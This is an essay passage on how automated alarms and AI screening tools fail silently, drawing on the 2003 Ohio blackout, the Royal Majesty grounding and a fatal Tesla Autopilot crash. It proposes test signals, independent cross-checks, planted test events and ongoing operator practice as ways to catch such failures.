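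Other studies find the same overlap. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, where an AI was the first reader and a radiologist the second, the AI missed 32 of the 45 cancers that the radiologists missed. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* looked at women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI marked the correct place in only three of 18 cancers that screening readers had missed.

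AI and human readers often miss different cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which AI and readers had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the readers missed. In a prospective study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, replacing one of two radiologists with AI would have found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, but missed four or five that they had found.

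A more cautious scheme lets the AI decide only when it is confident. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that Sarah Verboom and colleagues used this scheme to cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or detection rates. Verboom found that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about. The scheme therefore gives radiologists the images they find hardest, and it depends on the AI being uncertain about the cancers it would otherwise miss.

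When no radiologist reads the cleared images, a screening program also loses a way to notice that the software has got worse. The program could have radiologists read a random tenth of those images, but at the Norwegian rate they would find about one cancer for every 65,000 images cleared. If the software began to miss twice as many cancers, the sample might not show it for years. Interval cancers would eventually reveal the change, but only after women had become ill.

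Adding mammograms with known cancers to the normal workload would give an answer sooner. Kunar and colleagues describe a study in which Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 such mammograms to a clinic's workload over six months. A screening program could run images like these through the software, including cancers of the kinds it tends to miss, and record which ones it clears. The program could also show the images to some radiologists with a low score attached and to others with no score, to measure how much a wrong "normal" verdict changes what they find.

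## Three accidents in which silence was taken to mean safety

A screening program can test whether its software still detects cancer by adding known cancers to its workload. The operators in three well-documented accidents had no such test. They relied on alarms that would have stayed silent whether or not there was danger, so the silence was not evidence of safety.

The alarms were silent for different reasons. At an Ohio electric utility in 2003, the alarm software had failed. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995, the alarm was running, but it compared two position estimates that came from the same instruments, so the estimates could agree while both were wrong. In a Tesla at Mountain View, California, in 2018, the collision warning was working but was not designed to detect the kind of object in the car's path. An operator hears nothing in all three cases, but needs a different check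 to find each fault.

### Ohio, 2003: the alarm software had stopped

The blackout of August 14, 2003 affected an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began on lines that the utility FirstEnergy ran from a control room in Ohio. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the control room's computers normally raised an alarm when a switch changed position or when a voltage or current went outside its limits. Operators heard a sound, saw a message and could read a log of past alarms.

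Shortly after 14:14 the alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up and overflowed, and no more alarms appeared. Most other functions still worked, and operators could have called up accurate data about their lines on their screens. Neighboring organizations kept receiving the same data.

| Time | Event | What the control room did or knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives | Notices nothing |
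| 14:27 | A major line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | Hears of it at 14:32 from a neighboring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), but has no alarm |
| 14:41–14:54 | The computer running the alarm software fails, then its backup | Is not told, although both computers page the support staff |
| 15:05 | A second major line touches a tree and stays off | Does not know |
| 15:08 | Support staff restart the main computer, but the alarm software stays frozen | Is not told |
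| 15:19 | AEP calls again with confirmation from its equipment | Replies that it has no alarms and sees no problem |
| 15:32 | A third major line touches a tree and stays off | Soon gets worried calls from power plants |
| 15:41 | The line that failed at 14:27 goes off for good | Tells the support staff at 15:42 that the computers are not updating |

"I think we've got something seriously sick," the operator said in that last call. It came 88 minutes after the last alarm. (One operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or added it afterwards.)

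Before 15:42 the operators had dismissed better evidence because their alarms were silent. At 14:51 they discussed AEP's first call and were concerned that they had seen no sign of the event, but they did not pursue it. The silence also misled people outside the room. A minute after the 15:19 call, AEP decided to treat its own equipment's readings as a "fluke". The regional grid coordinator had also received notice of the disconnected lines, but its operators missed it, partly because they had to look up which line each switch belonged to.

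The operators skipped a small check. AEP had named a particular line, and looking up the switches at one end of it takes perhaps a minute, but the operator did so only when AEP called again at 15:45. Watching the whole grid without alarms would have been harder, because it meant scanning many displays repeatedly, and the task force says it would have been hard to pick out the important ones. The blackout caused losses of between $4 billion and $10 billion in the United States. No operator could have foreseen losses that large, but by the checking rule even a small chance of an unseen line failure would have justified a minute's work.

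Knowing earlier that the alarms had failed would probably have helped the operators. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by NERC, the power industry's own reliability organization, says that operators who knew about the dead alarms could have found the 15:05 failure shortly after it happened. The task force's simulations suggest that cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept another line in service. That line failed at 16:06, and NERC concluded that the cascade would have been difficult or impossible to stop after that.

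### How long silence counts against the alarm

The operators had another clue that required no telephone call. FirstEnergy's alarms normally sounded often, so a long silence was itself unusual.

Suppose an alarm sounds four times an hour on average and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dead. Two hours pass without a sound. Out of a million such alarms, 1,000 are dead and therefore silent. If alarms come at random moments, independently of each other, a working alarm stays silent for two hours with probability e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000, so about 335 of the 999,000 working alarms are also silent. Of the 1,335 silent alarms, about 75% are dead.

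In general,

**odds that the alarm is dead = odds beforehand × e^(alarms expected during the silence)**

| Length of silence | Alarms expected | Chance that the alarm is dead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 | 0.7% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 5% |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | 6 | 29% |
| 2 hours | 8 | 75% |
| 3 hours | 12 | 99.4% |

The chance stays low for an hour and then climbs fast. After one uneventful hour, people have little reason to worry, which may be why they seldom notice when the second hour becomes suspicious.

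NERC says that scores of routine alarms would have printed during FirstEnergy's silence on a typical day. If "scores" means 40 in 90 minutes, eight expected alarms had already failed to print by 14:32, when AEP first called. From the same starting chance of 1 in 1,000, those missing alarms alone made it 75% likely that the alarm system had failed. By 14:51 the odds that it had failed were more than 10,000 to 1. The starting chance was arguably higher, since FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarm software had failed before.

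The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that alarms arrive at random times. Real alarms often come in bursts, because one fault sets off several. If the same four alarms an hour arrived in clusters of eight, one cluster every two hours on average, a working alarm would be silent through 37% of two-hour periods. In that case, two hours of silence would raise the chance of a dead alarm only from 0.1% to 0.3%. The average rate can also change with the time of day. On August 14 the calculation probably understated the chance of a dead alarm, because voltages were falling and lines were failing, so a working system would have sounded more than usual.

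If the chance that an alarm is dead starts at 1 in 1,000, about seven expected alarms have to fail to sound before it is as likely to be dead as working. A system that normally sounds four times an hour reaches that point in an hour and three-quarters, but one that sounds once a year takes seven years. A system with few false alarms is more pleasant to work with, but its failure takes much longer to notice.

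### Royal Majesty, 1995: an alarm that compared an estimate with itself

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. It ran aground near Nantucket Island the next night, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

This account comes from *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The ship's navigator tested the equipment in the half hour before departure and found it in perfect order. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS receiver's antenna came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's compass heading and speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea, which pushed the ship west by an average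 of half a mile an hour.

Several alarms could have warned the crew:

| Alarm | Why it did not warn the officers |
|---|---|
| GPS receiver's own alarm | It chirped for one second in the chart room, behind the main console, and the installer had not connected the louder external alarm |
| Position alarm on the autopilot | It compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own estimate, and both now came from the same compass and speed readings |
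| Depth alarm | Its limit was 0 meters, the setting for harbors, instead of the usual 3 |

The officers relied on the autopilot's position alarm, which was loud and sounded whenever the autopilot's position and the GPS receiver's differed by more than 200 meters. When satellite reception had been bad before, the receiver's position had jumped about and usually set off the alarm, so the officers had good reason to expect it to sound if the GPS had trouble. But this time the receiver was making the same estimate as the autopilot, so the two positions stayed almost identical while both drifted away from the true position.

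Part of the fault was a mismatch between two manufacturers' designs, each of which made some sense alone. The receiver marked its data as invalid when it lost the satellite signal, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that mark. They expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or a position that never changed.

For the rest of the voyage the receiver also showed the letters "SOL" and "DR", which meant that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. All the officers on watch knew what the letters meant, but all said they had not seen them. Yet every hour they read the coordinates off the same small screen to plot the ship's position on a chart, as the master required. Every plot used the receiver's own figures, so this apparent check on the automation repeated its error more than 30 times in a row.

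The crew could have checked the ship's position against a second receiver nearby, for the land-based radio system Loran-C, which was working and showed the correct position after the grounding. The second officer said he used it only as a backup. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found them about a mile apart. It is hard to see how his testimony can be right, because the gap was by then more than 14 miles if the ship drifted steadily. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

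Suppose a comparison takes a few minutes of an officer's time, worth $10. If it could prevent a $7 million loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of catching a dangerous error is greater than 1 in 700,000. The receiver had worked well on the ship for about three years, but a record like that could not show that it was that reliable.

As the ship neared land, the officers interpreted other evidence to fit the display. The chief officer took a radar target for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, though it was probably a different buoy about 15 miles away. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. When lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead, the second officer did nothing. At about 22:20 the ship veered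 unexpectedly. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. The crew compared the two receivers and discovered the error only after the ship grounded at 22:25.

The depth alarm might have given them up to 40 minutes' notice. Like FirstEnergy's dead alarms, it stayed silent, but in this case somebody had effectively switched it off for a sensible reason and nobody had switched it back on.

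### Mountain View, 2018: a warning built for other obstacles

On the morning of March 23, 2018, a man was driving to work in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. Autopilot held the car's speed and distance from the car ahead and steered within the lane, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

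Autopilot steered left 5.9 seconds before the crash, out of the lane and into the paved triangle between the highway and an exit. Faded lane markings may have confused its cameras. Two seconds later it no longer detected a car ahead and began to accelerate toward the speed the driver had set. The car hit a crash attenuator, a cushion at the end of a concrete barrier, at about 71 mph. The driver neither braked nor steered, and died of his injuries. Another crash had flattened the attenuator 11 days earlier, and the NTSB found that the driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it.

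The car's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not activate, and the NTSB found no fault in them. Tesla had designed them mainly to recognize vehicles, and the US government's tests used only vehicle shapes at speeds up to 45 mph. Their hit rate for a crash attenuator at 71 mph was therefore about zero. The warning's NPV over all driving was surely very high, because there is usually nothing to hit, but a high overall NPV doesn't show that the road is clear of objects the system cannot detect.

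Drivers can easily miss this distinction. The manual contained more than 50 warnings about the limits of the automation, but drivers learn mostly from experience. If a collision warning has alerted them to slowing cars, they may assume that it detects anything ahead. The reasoning of the driver in this accident is unknown. Records from his phone show that a game was open and probably in use, and the NTSB concluded that it had most likely distracted him.

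The driver could have checked Autopilot by looking through the windshield. The view was clear, the markings around the triangle were worn but visible, and there were traffic cones and a fallen barricade in front of the attenuator. A driver who looked up every three seconds would have had about three seconds left to react. The checking rule clearly favors looking up, because the risk was a fatal crash, however unlikely, and looking up would only have interrupted a game. But a person can apply the rule only if they think of the silence as something to check. Autopilot also warned the driver when it didn't detect his hands turning the wheel slightly, but its first audible warning came 15 seconds after a visual one, which was far too slow for an error that led to a crash in six seconds.

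Two months earlier, in Culver City, California, another Tesla on Autopilot had struck a parked fire truck. Its collision warning did sound, but 0.49 seconds before the impact, too late for any driver to use. Counting that warning as a hit would still improve the system's statistics.

Later systems have had similar accidents. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with partial automation hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, one of them in San Antonio in February 2024. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, partial automation is still considerably limited in detecting hazards, and monitoring the driver's hands on the wheel does not adequately keep drivers attentive.

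### Showing that an alarm still works

The evidence for remedies is mostly investigators' judgments of what would have changed the outcome, since nobody has run a trial of them on ships or power grids. We can still say which remedy would have exposed which fault.

| Remedy | Dead alarm | Alarm watching the wrong thing | Alarm that cannot detect this kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular "still working" signal | Yes | No | No |
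| Separate alarm for failed parts | Yes | Yes, if it covers the failed sensor | No |
| Check against an independent source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planted test event | Yes | Yes, if the test begins at the sensor | Yes, if the test includes that kind of event |

A regular test signal is the simplest way to detect a failed alarm. If FirstEnergy's alarm software had produced a test alarm every five minutes, the first missed test would have come by about 14:20, some 45 minutes before the 15:05 line failure. The signal has to pass through the function it is meant to check. When support staff restarted the computer at 15:08, its diagnostics showed every expected program running, although the alarm software was still frozen.

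Somebody or something also has to notice when the signal stops. FirstEnergy's control room had paper charts that drew grid readings continuously, and when both computers failed at 14:54, the pens drew flat lines. There is no sign that anyone noticed. A separate device that sounds an alarm when the signal stops is therefore better than a light that goes out.

FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn that its alarm software had failed, and NERC lists the missing alarm among the causes of the blackout. Automatic pages did tell support staff that computers had failed, but the staff did not tell the operators. On the Royal Majesty, the receiver's alarm sounded for one second in another room. The NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them. NERC required FirstEnergy to write a procedure for telling operators when a critical function fails and for testing that function afterwards.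 A full test at 15:08 would have exposed the frozen software 24 minutes before the 15:32 line failure.

A check can catch any of these faults, but only if it shares nothing with the alarm. The NTSB recommended that the autopilot's manufacturer make its systems automatically compare positions from several receivers. Near Bermuda, the officers expected the GPS and Loran-C positions to agree within about a mile. An alarm set to sound when they differed by two miles would have gone off roughly four hours after the cable failed, more than a day before the grounding.

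How often to check depends on how quickly a hidden failure can cause harm. On the ship, harm took 33 hours, so one real comparison in each four-hour watch would have been more than enough. In Ohio it took under two hours, so a check at each change of shift could easily have come too late. In the Tesla it took six seconds, so only watching the road would have worked.

Planted events test the whole chain from sensor to operator. Deliberately disconnecting the ship's antenna would probably have shown the crew that the position alarm stayed silent when the signal was lost. The navigator's test before departure could not show this, because it found the equipment working at the time but did not include a failure. For cars, the NTSB recommended that government tests include roadside safety hardware and crossing vehicles. A test that uses only the rear ends of cars can't reveal that a system ignores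 barriers.

One planted event is enough to reveal a dead alarm, but detecting a partial decline takes many more. A tester would need to plant about 250 events to have an 80% chance of confirming that a detector's hit rate has fallen from 90% to 85%.

### How large a decline people notice

People have the same difficulty when they watch for a decline themselves. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In training, they learned how often the aid was right, which was either 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 trials, its accuracy either stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points without notice, and they pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had declined.

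The table shows the chance that a typical participant had pressed the button by the end, calculated from the published model.

| Actual drop in accuracy | Aid that began at 75% | Aid that began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

After only 20 trials, a ten-point drop had led to a report about 14% of the time in both groups. That drop doubled the number of errors for the aid that began at 90%.

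Tan and colleagues summarize the results as thresholds, meaning the drop at which half of the reports would have come in. After 100 trials the threshold was 2.5 points for the aid that began at 75% and 4.6 points for the aid that began more reliable. They conclude that people who start with a more reliable aid need a larger decline before they report it. That seems right for small declines, but the low threshold for the worse aid doesn't mean that people could perceive a drop of 2.5 points, because nearly a third of them would have reported a failure when nothing had changed. The thresholds after 20 trials, 16 and 18 points, are also extrapolations, since no participant experienced a drop of more than ten points.

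These participants had far better conditions than most operators, because they verified the aid's individual outputs and knew to look for a decline. Someone who checks one silence in ten would need roughly ten times as many silences to collect the same evidence. The analysis also combines misses with false alarms, which are easier to notice than misses outside the laboratory. Tan and colleagues suggest that displays should summarize an aid's recent performance so that scattered errors add up to a visible trend. To include misses, such a display would need correct answers, which planted events could supply.

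### Keeping the skill to check

Discovering that an alarm has failed helps only if someone can monitor the system without it. FirstEnergy's operators would have had to find problems by reading displays, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that they had learned on the job, had never faced a major disturbance and had no simulator training for emergencies.

A good automated checker makes this problem worse, according to a model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). An organization pays to keep its staff in practice, and their skill helps to find errors whether or not the checker is working. A better checker makes that skill less useful on days when the checker works, so the organization pays for less practice. In the model's main example, a better checker raises the share of errors found on those days from 86.8% to 99.3%. But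 when it first fails, staff find only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% in an organization that had the weaker checker.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not measure any real organization. They also do not show that the better checker is a bad choice. Even if the detection rates at the start of a failure lasted throughout, the better checker would let fewer errors through overall unless it was down more than about 19% of the time. In the model, staff recover some skill during a long failure, which favors the better checker further. The reason to choose the weaker checker would be that failures come when errors are most harmful, or that the organization cannot accept some errors at any time.

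Gan and Gan also point out that a plan to retrain staff after a failure offers no protection until the training takes effect. If skill fades by 10% a month and new training takes four months to have an effect, an organization needs to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum it requires.

Real-world evidence suggests that skill fades, but it isn't conclusive. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies that doctors did without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort could explain some of the fall. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flight practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience.

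Some regulators already require practice. US reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, and must practice specified abnormal events every year. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. These rules set a minimum amount of practice but don't measure what people can still detect without help. In 2016 government auditors found that the US aviation regulator was poorly equipped to determine even how often pilots flew by hand.

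The model assumes that the organization knows when its checker has failed. In Ohio and on the Royal Majesty nobody knew, so the operators trusted the silence and did not use whatever skill they had. To measure both problems, a supervisor could run an unannounced drill under safe conditions, switching off the alarms and planting a few faults while a second team watches the real system. The time until someone questions the silence would show how well the operators monitor their alarms, and the share of faults they then find would show how well they can manage without them.
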